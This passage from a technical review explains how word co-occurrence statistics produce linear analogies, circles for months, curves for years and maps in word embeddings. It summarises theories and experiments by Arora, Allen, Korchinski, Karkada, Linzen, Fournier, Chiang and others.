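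If the ratios were exactly equal for every χ, the four words' rows in the PMI table would form a perfect parallelogram, and so would vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table. But the argument assumes equal ratios. It doesn't establish why text should have them, how many dimensions the vectors need, or which analogies a model will learn first.

### A random walk through topics

*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) starts from a model of how text is generated. At each moment the text has a topic, represented by a vector c that drifts slowly and at random. Each word has a fixed vector v, and the probability that it comes next is proportional to e^(c·v). Words whose vectors point towards the current topic are likely to appear, and because the topic changes slowly, they tend to appear near each other.

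Their main assumption is isotropy, which means that the word vectors have no preferred direction and spread out evenly around the origin. The sum of e^(c·v) over all words, which turns these numbers into probabilities, is then nearly the same for every topic. If Z is that sum and each vector has d numbers,

log P(w) ≈ |v_w|² / 2d − log Z,

log P(w,w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z.

Applying the first formula to each word and subtracting both results from the second formula gives PMI(w,w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d. The dot products of vectors with few dimensions can therefore fit PMI, whereas Levy and Goldberg's proof needed vectors with very many dimensions.

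Arora and colleagues also use isotropy to explain why analogies survive errors in this fit. The errors appear to be larger than the margin between the right answer and the runner-up, so the arithmetic could pick the wrong word. They argue that isotropy reduces the effect of the errors when a large vocabulary is represented in a small number of dimensions. They reject the common alternative explanation, that smaller models generalize better, because the models aren't trained on analogies, so there is no reason to expect a smaller one to be better at them.

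Arora and colleagues assume that word vectors are spread fairly uniformly, and they found that trained vectors are. Allen and colleagues proved that the rows of the full PMI table cannot be, because a uniform spread would include rows with only positive entries. Such a row would belong to a word that makes every word in the vocabulary more likely, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to one. The proof does not cover the short vectors that Arora and colleagues make their assumption about.

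Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues raise an objection that also applies to the short vectors in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). If the vectors had no preferred direction, they would vary equally along every dimension, and the PMI matrix would have d identical eigenvalues. But on Wikipedia text, the eigenvalues are spread over a broad range. The leading eigenvectors also have recognizable meanings that correlate with analogy relations, which would be unlikely if relations like gender played no part in organizing the space.

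### Paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, make no assumption about how the vectors are spread. They say that a word paraphrases a set of words if it has the same neighbours as the words in the set have when they all occur together. *King*, for example, may paraphrase {*man*, *royal*}. One set can also paraphrase another. On their account, the analogy works because the same words are found around *king* and *woman* together as around *queen* and *man* together.

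They prove that

queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error,

where each name stands for that word's row of PMI values. The paraphrase error measures how differently the two sets predict each context word. The dependence error measures how far the words within each set are from occurring independently. The constant log k in word2vec's scores cancels, because each set has two words.

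The equation holds for any four words, even unrelated ones, if the errors are large enough, so it explains analogies only if the errors are small for real ones. The explanation also requires compression to roughly preserve sums of rows, which Allen and Hospedales assume for word2vec. Fitting PMI by least squares preserves sums exactly, and Allen and colleagues got 42.5% of analogies right this way on text8, a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia, compared with 28.3% for word2vec. Karkada and colleagues found the opposite ranking on a much larger corpus, so this result is only weak support for the explanation.

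*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) measured the errors on text8. With a five-word window, only 16% of the required word sets, such as *king* and *woman*, ever occurred together, and the errors are undefined for the rest. Allen and Hospedales had assumed a corpus and window large enough to avoid this problem. But word2vec trained with the same window still solved analogies at the expected level, so it evidently doesn't need the sets to occur together.

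For the sets that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar checked how many of 100 million possible word pairs were closer paraphrases than the pair the analogy requires. The required pair ranked outside the closest million on average in 29 of the 30 relations they could test. These ranks may exaggerate the error, because the measure also counts a difference in overall frequency between two pairs, which Allen and Hospedales's definition ignores. The 16% figure doesn't have this problem and is the more damaging result.

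### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues propose a reason for the equal ratios. In their model, each word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, and male or not, much as psychologists have long described words by lists of features. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest case, where both values of an attribute are equally common, sharing a value multiplies two words' co-occurrence by 1 + s and having different values multiplies it by 1 − s, where s is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1.

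*King* and *queen* differ only in gender, and so do *man* and *woman*. For any context word, every factor except gender cancels from both ratios, so the ratios are exactly equal.

Independence also determines the eigenvectors. For a single attribute, the table of co-occurrence relative to chance has 1 + s on the diagonal and 1 − s elsewhere. Adding a second attribute replaces each entry with that entry times the second attribute's table. The result is a Kronecker product, so its eigenvectors and eigenvalues are products of those of the small tables. Each small table has a constant eigenvector, (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2, and a contrast eigenvector, (1, −1), with eigenvalue 2s. The full table therefore has one constant eigenvector, one eigenvector for each attribute, and many more for combinations of attributes.

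Take two attributes, royal and male, each with a strength of 0.5. Agreement multiplies co-occurrence by 1.5 and disagreement by 0.5.

| Attributes shared | Example | Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | *king* with itself | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| One | *king* and *queen* | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| None | *king* and *woman* | 0.25 | −1.39 |

With the columns in the order *king*, *queen*, *man*, *woman*, the PMI rows are

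king = (0.81, −0.29, −0.29, −1.39),

man = (−0.29, −1.39, 0.81, −0.29),

woman = (−1.39, −0.29, −0.29, 0.81).

Then *king* − *man* + *woman* is (−0.29, 0.81, −1.39, −0.29), which is exactly the row for *queen*. The analogy works because PMI is a logarithm, so the effects of the two attributes add, and changing one attribute always changes the row by the same amount.

The effects multiply in the raw ratios, so the same calculation gives (1.75, 1.25, −0.75, 1.75) instead of the row for *queen*, which is (0.75, 2.25, 0.25, 0.75). The difference is (1, −1, −1, 1), which is the royal contrast multiplied by the male contrast.

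This product matters more as the vectors get longer. The raw table has eigenvalues of 4 for the constant, 2 for each attribute and 1 for the product. Vectors of three numbers leave out the product, so the four words form an exact parallelogram. A fourth number adds 0.5 to *king* and *woman* and −0.5 to *queen* and *man*. *King* − *man* + *woman* then has 1.5 in that position, and its distance is 2 from *queen* but only 1.73 from *king* and from *woman*. The longer vectors reproduce the table perfectly, but the analogy fails unless the search excludes the words in the question.

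The solvable version of word2vec fits M*, which lies between these two cases. In the example, M* takes the values 0.77, −0.29 and −1.20. The eigenvalue of the product falls to 0.14, compared with 1.97 for each attribute, and *queen* is the nearest word by a wide margin. The arithmetic can therefore work even when the target only approximates the logarithm.

When there are many attributes of different strengths, vectors built from the raw table can store the product of two strong attributes before a weaker single attribute. For example, two attributes with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 have a product of 0.72, which ranks above a single attribute with a strength of 0.3. No vector length then includes all the attributes without any products. The PMI table has no products, and in the model its analogies are perfect once the vectors have at least d numbers. Its eigenvalues are unequal because the strengths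 are unequal, which fits the broad range of eigenvalues on Wikipedia.

The basic model requires a word for every combination of attributes, and every word must be either male or female. Korchinski and colleagues relax both requirements. The structure persists despite noise and the removal of most words, and the contrast between male and female remains when they add a neutral value for words like *table*. They acknowledge that the model does not fit words with several meanings, such as *bank*, or attributes that form hierarchies.

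### Accuracy on Wikipedia

To test this on real text, Korchinski and colleagues counted word pairs in Wikipedia for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They calculated vectors of different lengths from the raw ratios and from their logarithms. A pair that never occurs has a ratio of zero, which has no logarithm, so they added 0.01 to every ratio. This keeps the lowest PMI at about −4.6. They scored the vectors on a standard set of 19,544 analogies from Mikolov and colleagues, such as "*hand* is to *hands* as *rat* is to *rats*".

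Accuracy began to rise with only a few dimensions and differed between types of analogy. The logarithm of the ratios always gave higher accuracy than the raw ratios, and its accuracy levelled off when the vectors had many dimensions.

This agrees with the model, but the advantage of the logarithm has another possible explanation. A pair that occurs 1,000 times as often as chance predicts has a raw ratio of 1,000 and a PMI of 6.9. A few such pairs dominate a least-squares fit to the raw ratios, whether or not words consist of independent attributes. The added 0.01 probably matters too, because it prevents nearly absent pairs from dominating the fit to PMI, as they did in Karkada and colleagues' least-squares fit.

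### What an analogy score measures

The standard test asks questions such as "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what?" and does not allow any of the three given words as the answer. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, trained word2vec on Wikipedia and a large web corpus and tested it without this rule. The word nearest to the result of the arithmetic (here *king* − *man* + *woman*) was the third given word (*woman*) in 93% of cases and the second (*king*) in another 5%, so the arithmetic alone almost never gave the right answer.

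Linzen points out that a person solving the analogy would also rule out the words in the question. But the score is supposed to be evidence about the geometry of the vectors, and excluding those words allows correct answers even when the offsets are inconsistent. For example, if *bananas* is the nearest word to *banana*, adding any small offset to *banana* will give *bananas* as the answer.

Linzen measured this with baselines that ignore or misuse the offset. Choosing the word nearest to the third word got 70% of plurals right, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45%. Across all types of analogy, the standard method averaged 60%, 36 percentage points more than the nearest-word baseline. So the offset does contribute, but by much less than the standard method's score suggests.

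Accuracy also varied widely between relations, from 13% to 90%, and was poor for currencies and for adverbs formed from adjectives. If the offsets are consistent, reversing the questions should make no difference, because the same offset is used backwards. Yet accuracy fell from 90% to 53% on common capitals, and from 69% to 17% on American cities and their states. The second drop is partly expected, because many cities share a state and so their offsets can't all be the same.

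Linzen also compared window sizes, and a window of two words gave the lowest overall score, 53%, but the largest lead over the baselines. So the model with the best overall score doesn't necessarily have the most consistent offsets.

### How parallel the offsets are

*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) explains why the arithmetic tends to return a word from the question. For vectors of length one, *queen* can beat *woman* only if the dot product of the two offsets, *king* minus *man* and *queen* minus *woman*, is greater than one minus the cosine between *queen* and *woman*. If the offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must be above 0.5, so the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees.

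In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, average cosines were well below that. Fournier and colleagues used 40 relations, each with 50 word pairs, in four broad types. To see how much of the parallelism depended on the correct pairing, they also shuffled the pairs within each relation, so that *France* might go with *Beijing*. The pairing score in the table is the probability that two correct offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so chance is 0.5.

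| Relation type | Cosine, correct pairs | Cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as plurals | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge, such as capitals | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning, such as synonyms and antonyms | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

With the same vectors, accuracy on inflection analogies fell from 68.6% under the standard rules to 9.9% when the question's own words were allowed as answers. Accuracy on word formation fell from 15.8% to 0.5%. For synonyms, antonyms and similar relations, it was only 6.3% even under the standard rules.

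The shuffled pairs show how offsets can be parallel without encoding a relation. If countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, the offset from *France* to *Beijing* has much the same direction as the offset from *France* to *Paris*. For world knowledge, the correct pairs are only slightly more parallel than the shuffled ones, so most of the apparent regularity comes from this separation between regions.

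The standard test can also rank models wrongly. Numberbatch, whose word vectors draw on a knowledge base as well as text, got only 36% of inflection analogies right but had a pairing score of 0.924, higher than word2vec's.

These results rule out the strong claim that a relation is one fixed offset from any word to its partner. For inflection, they still allow a weaker claim, that each offset consists of a shared part plus unrelated variation. In that case, a cosine of 0.295 means that the shared part makes up about 30% of the offset's squared length. Karkada and colleagues similarly describe offsets as a common direction plus noise. Averaging many offsets removes much of the noise, so the common direction can be measurable even if a single pair gives a poor estimate of it.

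The attribute model, in its exact form, predicts a cosine of 1 between the offsets of word pairs that have the same relation. It can explain the part that the offsets share, but the rest must be attributed to noise and to everything the model leaves out. It fits inflection best, where the two words of a pair plausibly differ in one attribute. For most other relations, the evidence that vectors encode the correct pairings is weak.

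The criticism is weaker against the claim that properties are directions. Telling capitals from countries only requires the two groups to lie in different regions, and the shuffled offsets suggest that they do. A linear probe could use that difference to recognize a capital, even if the vectors contained almost no information about which country it belongs to.

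## Theory: how co-occurrence produces circles, curves and maps

A yes-or-no attribute such as gender produces a parallelogram, but time of year, date and location vary continuously. Researchers studying the internals of language models have found that words for these form other regular patterns. The months lie on a circle. Years lie on a long curve that also bends back and forth in further dimensions. These bends are called ripples. Cities form no obvious figure in a plot, but a linear probe can recover their latitude and longitude.

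In their 2026 work on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues found the same shapes in word embeddings and derived them from co-occurrence. They counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles (2.72 billion tokens), giving closer pairs more weight and using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They calculated the vectors from M* instead of training word2vec, so their results apply to word2vec only as far as the solvable model does.

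### From a calendar to a circle

The main assumption is that no month is special. How often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them, so January and February are as strongly associated as November and December. In symbols,

P(i,j) = P(i) P(j) × F(distance between i and j),

where F can be any reasonable function. This property is a translation symmetry, because moving both months along by the same amount changes nothing. M* depends only on the ratio of P(i,j) to P(i) P(j), so it has the same symmetry. If one writes M* for the months as a table, each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a table is a circulant matrix, and its eigenvectors are the same whatever numbers it contains.

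As an example, take the four seasons, and suppose M* is 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.2 for opposite ones.

| Eigenvector (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1.2 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1.2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.4 |

Principal components describe differences from the average, so the constant eigenvector drops out. Of the next two eigenvectors, one contrasts spring with autumn and the other contrasts summer with winter. Scaling each to length one and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue puts the seasons at four evenly spaced points on a circle, with spring at (0.77, 0), summer at (0, 0.77), autumn at (−0.77, 0) and winter at (0, −0.77). The last eigenvector adds a third coordinate, 0.32 for spring and autumn and −0.32 for summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle.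 The months form the same saddle shape in three dimensions, which researchers call a "Pringle" after the potato crisp.

With twelve months, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. To see why, take a cosine wave around the year and multiply it by M*. Each row computes a weighted sum of the wave's values, centred on that row's own month. The months b before and b after the centre have equal weights, and

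cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos(a) cos(b),

so together they contribute a fixed multiple of the wave's value at the centre. The whole sum is then also a fixed multiple of that value, which is what makes the wave an eigenvector. For a wave with n cycles a year, the eigenvalue is

C(0) + 2C(1) cos(30°n) + 2C(2) cos(60°n) + … + 2C(5) cos(150°n) + C(6) cos(180°n),

where C(d) is the value of M* for months d apart. For n from 1 to 5, the sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs and each pair puts the months on a circle. On the first circle, neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart. On the second they are 60 degrees apart, so the year goes round twice and January falls on the same point as July.

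Symmetry alone does not determine which circle is largest. If months half a year apart occurred together unusually often, the second circle could be the largest, and a plot of the top two components would then show six points instead of twelve.

### How large each wave is

The sizes depend on how association declines with distance. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential curve describes the decline well, so each extra month of separation reduces the association by about the same factor. They measure time so that the whole cycle runs from −1 to 1, and σ is the distance over which the association falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. A mention of January near April may refer to this January or the next, so they add up the exponential over all repetitions of the year. The variance of a component is then proportional to

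a² = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²), where k = πn.

If σ = 1, the association falls by a factor of e over half a year, and a² is 0.184 for one cycle a year and 0.049 for two. Each component of the first circle therefore carries about 3.7 times as much variance as each component of the second, and the first circle accounts for 59% of the total. So the top two components show a plain circle, and the saddle appears only with a third component.

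The formula is the limit for a very large number of words. The exact version for twelve points gives a ratio of 3.5. The ratio also depends on σ, approaching 4 if the association declines slowly and falling to 1.3 at σ = 0.1, where months are associated with little beyond their immediate neighbours. Slow waves come first for any value of σ, but the margin is sometimes small.

### Years and other open sequences

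Years don't wrap around, so the first and last years have neighbours on only one side, and the argument from equal weights fails near the ends. Karkada and colleagues solved this case exactly for an exponential decline and a very large number of evenly spaced points. The components are still sine and cosine waves, and the formula for a² is the same, but the frequencies must satisfy a condition at the ends of the range and are no longer whole numbers of cycles. For σ = 1, the first four are as follows.

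| Component | Cycles over the whole range | a² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sine) | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 2 (cosine) | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| 3 (sine) | 1.56 | 0.08 |
| 4 (cosine) | 2.02 | 0.05 |

The first component rises through most of the range and turns back slightly at each end. The second is low at both ends and peaks in the middle. Plotted against each other, they form an arch with its ends curled in. Other pairs of components form Lissajous curves, the loops a point traces when it swings at different rates in two directions. The ripples are the higher components, which have the same form as the lower ones but are faster and smaller.

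Statisticians knew about the arch long before anyone looked for it in language models. Archaeologists found it when they arranged finds by date, and ecologists when they compared species at different altitudes. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed it in 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They assumed that members stand at equal intervals on a line from left to right, and that similarity declines exponentially with distance. The leading eigenvectors are then approximately sines and cosines, which produce a horseshoe. In the actual votes, each party formed its own horseshoe. We should therefore expect such curves whenever items have an order and similarity declines smoothly along it, even without language or a neural network.

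### How well the counts fit

Since the word vectors come directly from M*, comparing them with the predicted curves mainly tests whether the counts in Wikipedia are symmetric and exponential enough. For each interval between months, Karkada and colleagues plotted the average of M* across pairs of months that far apart and how much it varied. The exponential fits closely except at an interval of zero, where a month is paired with itself. They argue that this exception is harmless because adding a constant along the diagonal raises every eigenvalue by the same amount and leaves the eigenvectors and their order unchanged. But it does change the eigenvalues' relative sizes. For example, adding 1 to eigenvalues of 4 and 1 reduces their ratio from 4 to 2.5.

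Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test on the much smaller text8 corpus and measured the fit. The average value for each interval between months predicted the values for individual pairs with an R² of 0.87. The first four components matched the two predicted circles with a mean cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months. The median step was 31 degrees per month on the first circle and 66 on the second, close to the predicted 30 and 60. Both corpora come from English Wikipedia, so this is not evidence that other kinds of text have the same symmetry.

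The circle is present even before any model compresses the counts. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues recorded only whether each month's name appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text. Principal component analysis of the resulting twelve columns of ones and zeros placed the months in a circle.

Most of the exceptions have recognizable causes. *May* is also an auxiliary verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the principal components. Storan and colleagues instead separated the two senses in the text beforehand. The curve for the years 1700 to 2020 has kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that the war years co-occur with other years differently than we would expect from their dates alone.

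The theory also gets the absolute size of the components wrong in most cases, although their relative sizes and frequencies match. The basic derivation assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia matrix has some. Karkada and colleagues use the version of the model with two tables of vectors, where a negative eigenvalue adds to the variance of the word vectors just as a positive one does. The curve therefore depends on a corrected matrix, in which every eigenvalue of M* has been made positive. Calculating it requires the co-occurrences of the whole vocabulary, so they estimated σ from M* instead. They checked that the corrected matrix is also approximately symmetric for both months and years, which explains why the predicted shapes still appear.

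A more serious gap is that the exact results assume vectors long enough to reproduce M* completely, which could take thousands of numbers per word for this vocabulary. Compression could in principle discard the circle, but in practice it doesn't. The circle survives even when the researchers remove all month–month co-occurrences, because many other words also vary with the seasons.

Storan and colleagues extended the theory to symmetries other than moving along a line or around a cycle. They counted chords in 371 Bach chorales and looked at the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords). The counts stay approximately the same when all the notes shift by the same interval, or under a reflection that swaps major and minor chords. A version of M* with exactly this symmetry has only 19 free values and fits the real M* with an R² of 0.82. The theory then predicts interlocking circles of major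 and minor chords, and the predicted positions match the actual ones with a cosine of 0.98. This is useful evidence because chord sequences contain no sentences about which chords are close to each other.

They obtained a weaker result for stars and other objects in the night sky, where the predicted shape is a sphere. Using four astronomy books with 131,000 tokens in total, they recovered positions that had a mean cosine of 0.55 with the true ones. They calculate that they could not expect a much better result from a sample of this size.

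### Maps

On a flat map, a word has two coordinates, and the corresponding waves run across the map in different directions. If places stood on a regular grid whose edges wrapped around, the eigenvectors would be exactly such waves. The 48 contiguous US states are irregularly spaced and do have edges, so no formula gives their eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues calculated them numerically from an artificial matrix, in which the entry for two states is

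10 × exp(−distance/20),

with distance measured between the centres of the states in approximate degrees. Two states 20 degrees apart thus have 37% of the association that a state has with itself. Karkada and colleagues chose the 10 and the 20 by eye. A real entry of M* can't exceed 2, but the 10 affects only the scale of the vectors and not the pattern across the map.

The leading eigenvectors of this matrix vary slowly across the country, and those of the Wikipedia vectors look similar. This evidence is weaker than the results for months, because the researchers compared coloured maps by eye and reported no score for the match. The vectors also contain information about the states besides their location. Shorter vectors matched the artificial matrix better than longer ones.

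The exact formulas therefore no longer hold when the spacing is uneven, but the leading components still seem to vary slowly and later ones more quickly.

### Reading a coordinate from waves

A linear probe can only add up components with fixed weights, and no single wave is a straight line. But waves can add up to one. Between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π) × [sin(πx) − sin(2πx)/2 + sin(3πx)/3 − …],

so a probe that uses these weights, adjusted for the size of each component, recovers the coordinate x. If the vectors contain only the slowest waves, the probe misses the remaining terms of the sum. The wave with n cycles accounts for a share 6/(π²n²) of the coordinate's variance, and adding up these shares gives the best possible R². Each frequency takes two components, a sine and a cosine, although only the sine helps. Karkada and colleagues proved a simpler bound, that the relative squared error with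 r components is at most about

(12/π²) / (r − 1).

| Components | Best possible R² | R² guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | none |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

These figures are for a cycle, where the coordinate jumps from 1 back to −1, and slow waves reproduce a jump poorly. For years, which have no such jump, the first component alone gives an R² of 0.95 with the frequencies in the earlier table, and adding the third raises it to 0.99. The second contributes nothing because it has the same value at equal distances before and after the middle of the range. A very accurate date probe therefore requires little more than an association that declines smoothly with distance in time, which matters when interpreting published probes on language models.

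Recovering a place's two coordinates takes more components than recovering a single coordinate. The error bound for two coordinates falls with the square root of the number of components, so halving it takes about four times as many. Only waves that run straight along a coordinate help to recover it, but diagonal waves also take up components. With 100 components, the error bound is about 1.2% for one coordinate and 12% for two.

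Karkada and colleagues tested the bound for one coordinate on the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on 60 others. As they added components, the training error fell at about the predicted rate, but the test error rose to a peak at 60 components, where the probe has just enough freedom to fit every training year exactly, including the noise. A penalty on large weights removed the peak. The theorem describes only the best fit available, and does not guarantee that a probe trained on a few examples will find it.

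### Distances along the curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains the same shapes without mentioning word counts. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates and the number of days separating them. Its first assumption is that each value corresponds to one direction in the model's vector space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. A cycle therefore becomes a closed loop and a timeline becomes a curve with two ends, although either may be bent.

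Their second assumption is that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors declines with the square of the distance, starting at 1. If it is 1 − cd² at a small distance d, two vectors of length one are separated by

√(2 − 2(1 − cd²)) = √(2c) × d.

Each small step along the curve is then proportional to the corresponding step in the feature, so path lengths are proportional too. If c is 0.02 and d is in months, each month adds 0.2 to the path and the year forms a loop 2.4 long. Straight-line distance through the vector space is not proportional to the difference in the feature, because the line cuts across the curve's bends.

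To test this, Modell and colleagues estimated path lengths by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours. For the days of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, the path lengths correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. The evidence for colours around the colour wheel was weak. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the order along the curve was almost perfect, but later years were further apart. On a scale of log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation was 0.99. On this scale, the 1980s are 3.4 times as long as the first decade of the century.

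Modell and colleagues introduced the logarithmic scale after the even scale failed, so the figure of 0.99 describes the data rather than confirming a prediction. The result still conflicts with the simplest form of the symmetry assumption, in which equal numbers of years always have the same effect. Symmetry could hold on the logarithmic scale, but then the years would be unevenly spaced and the exact formulas would not apply. With their method, a single wrong link between neighbours can also create a shortcut that greatly distorts the estimated distances, and researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

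Modell and colleagues assume that similarity declines with distance, while Karkada and colleagues trace this decline to the text that the model is trained on. Path lengths also don't determine the shape, since a wire can bend in many ways without changing its length, whereas the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts each bend.

They also disagree about very short distances. With an exponential decline, similarity at first falls in proportion to the distance rather than its square. The step between two neighbouring vectors is then proportional to the square root of their separation. Doubling the number of points on the curve shortens each step by only about 30%, so the measured path gets about 41% longer, and it keeps growing with more points. Keeping only a few components avoids this, because a sum of a few slow waves is smooth. Modell and colleagues found that distances in the text embeddings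 fitted their theory only after they reduced the vectors to a few components, but they suspect a different cause, that similarity of meaning involves much more than the simple distances they tested.

Modell and colleagues suggest that the bends may be useful to a language model. When a value is represented along a curve through more dimensions instead of a straight line, the next layer can read off other functions of the value, such as its square, as well as the value itself. That may be true of transformers, but the ripples in word vectors can be explained without it, since nothing in word2vec uses them for a further calculation and horseshoes also appear in the data on votes in Congress.

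### Circles and maps without co-occurrence

These shapes can also have causes other than co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. They used the 1,000 largest cities and showed the network each pair at most once, so no two cities were associated in the data. The network still learned a map. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities it was not trained on with an R² of 0.98.

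The task produced this map because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to find a direction. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when Prieto and colleagues kept only the part of the vectors that encodes the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only that part. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face similarly develop circles without any correlations between their inputs.

Prieto and colleagues propose comparing the shape with correlations in the data. If neighbouring points on a circle stand for words that tend to occur together, co-occurrence is a plausible cause. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the task must be responsible. This test is hard to apply to language models, because the months are correlated in their training text and the models also have to answer questions about dates. Prieto and colleagues leave separating the two causes in real models to future research.

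## Experiments that remove chosen co-occurrences

Word2vec learns only from word pairs, so any circle or parallelogram in its vectors must come from those pairs, but it isn't obvious which ones. The months might form a circle because *January* occurs near *February*, or because both occur near *snow*. Researchers can test such explanations by deleting those pairs, retraining the model and checking whether the structure remains.

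Each deletion would require pretraining a transformer again, but word vectors take much less computation to train. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, trained 184 sets of them in about 1,980 hours on one 48-core machine, or about 11 hours per set. Calculating vectors directly from a co-occurrence table is faster still. Korchinski and colleagues ran all their simulations in under 150 minutes on one graphics processor.

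### Deleting sentences

Chiang and colleagues tested whether word2vec needs sentences containing both *Lisbon* and *Portugal* to complete analogies about capitals. For each relation, they deleted every sentence that contained both words of a known pair, trained new vectors and repeated the analogy test. Their main corpus was 80% of UMBC, a 3-billion-token collection of web text. Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer, so in another version they replaced each deleted sentence with two from the unused 20%, each containing one word of the pair. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, such as *Lisbon* and *Madrid*.

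Most runs used CBOW, a faster variant of word2vec that predicts the centre word from its neighbours' combined vectors. The table gives the percentage of analogies solved correctly for some relations, and the average for each test set, Google (6 relations) and BATS (20 relations).

| Relation | Full text | Pairs removed | Pairs replaced | Any two words removed | Any two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
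| World capitals | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| US cities and states | 14.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Family, such as *king* and *queen* | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Countries and nationalities | 86.4 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 83.1 |
| Names and occupations | 45.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
| Google average | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| BATS average | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 16.0 |

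On average, the vectors kept more than 80% of their accuracy when the pairs never shared a sentence. Some of the larger losses had little to do with the relation between the paired words. For names and occupations, strict removal deleted about a million sentences, and accuracy fell to 12.0%. Adding replacement text that did not restore the deleted combinations raised accuracy to 34.9%, so much of the loss must have come from having less text about people like Plato.

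Accuracy on world capitals fell by more than a third, so Chiang and colleagues understate the loss for geography when they describe the overall loss as marginal. The losses were even larger for skip-gram, the variant that the theory in earlier sections describes. When they trained skip-gram on Wikipedia, removing the pairs reduced accuracy from 70.0% to 44.6% on world capitals and from 19.9% to 8.9% on US cities and states.

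Given *Australia*, *Canberra* and *Spain*, the vectors trained without the pairs ranked *Barcelona* and *Valencia* highest and *Madrid* fifth. These errors indicate that the vectors still placed the answer among large Spanish cities but no longer identified the capital. This fits Fournier and colleagues' results with shuffled pairs. The general separation between countries and cities remains after the deletion, while the specific pairing depends more on sentences that contain both words.

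### Deleting entries from the table

Deleting a sentence such as *Madrid is the capital of Spain* also removes an occurrence of *Madrid* near *capital*. *Madrid* and *Spain* are both still common in the corpus, so if they never occur together, the model learns that they co-occur less often than chance. Their entry in M* drops to −2, whereas co-occurrence at the chance rate would give 0. *Barcelona* keeps its sentences with *Spain* and so gains an advantage over *Madrid*. Some of the loss on capitals may come from this false evidence rather than from the missing examples.

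Editing the co-occurrence table avoids both problems, because researchers can set the chosen entries to the chance value and leave the rest unchanged. Korchinski and colleagues did this in their attribute model, where each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes. They took one attribute, such as gender, and set the PMI to zero for every pair of words that differ only in that attribute.

With eight attributes of strength 0.5, the model has 256 words and each deleted entry is about 2.1. Every word has exactly one partner that differs only in gender, so the deletion changes one entry in each row of the table and can't move any eigenvalue by more than 2.1. Each attribute's eigenvalue is about 141, so this change is far too small to disturb the attributes, and *king* − *man* + *woman* still leads to *queen*. In simulations, the model solved analogies that involved the deleted attribute about as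 well as the others.

Random noise affects every entry, but its effects largely cancel. If each entry gets an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest eigenvalue of the noise is about twice the square root of the number of words. For 256 words, that is 32, compared with an eigenvalue of 141 for an attribute. With twelve attributes and 4,096 words, the figures are 128 and about 2,250. The attribute eigenvalues grow in proportion to the vocabulary, while the largest noise eigenvalue grows only with its square root. In the simulations, vectors from the PMI table still solved analogies very accurately with noise of about this size.

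Removing words from the vocabulary also does little harm, as long as many more words than attributes remain. Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the words in the twelve-attribute model, or about 600 words, which removed over 97% of the co-occurrence table. Even with some added noise, accuracy remained excellent when the vectors had at least twelve numbers.

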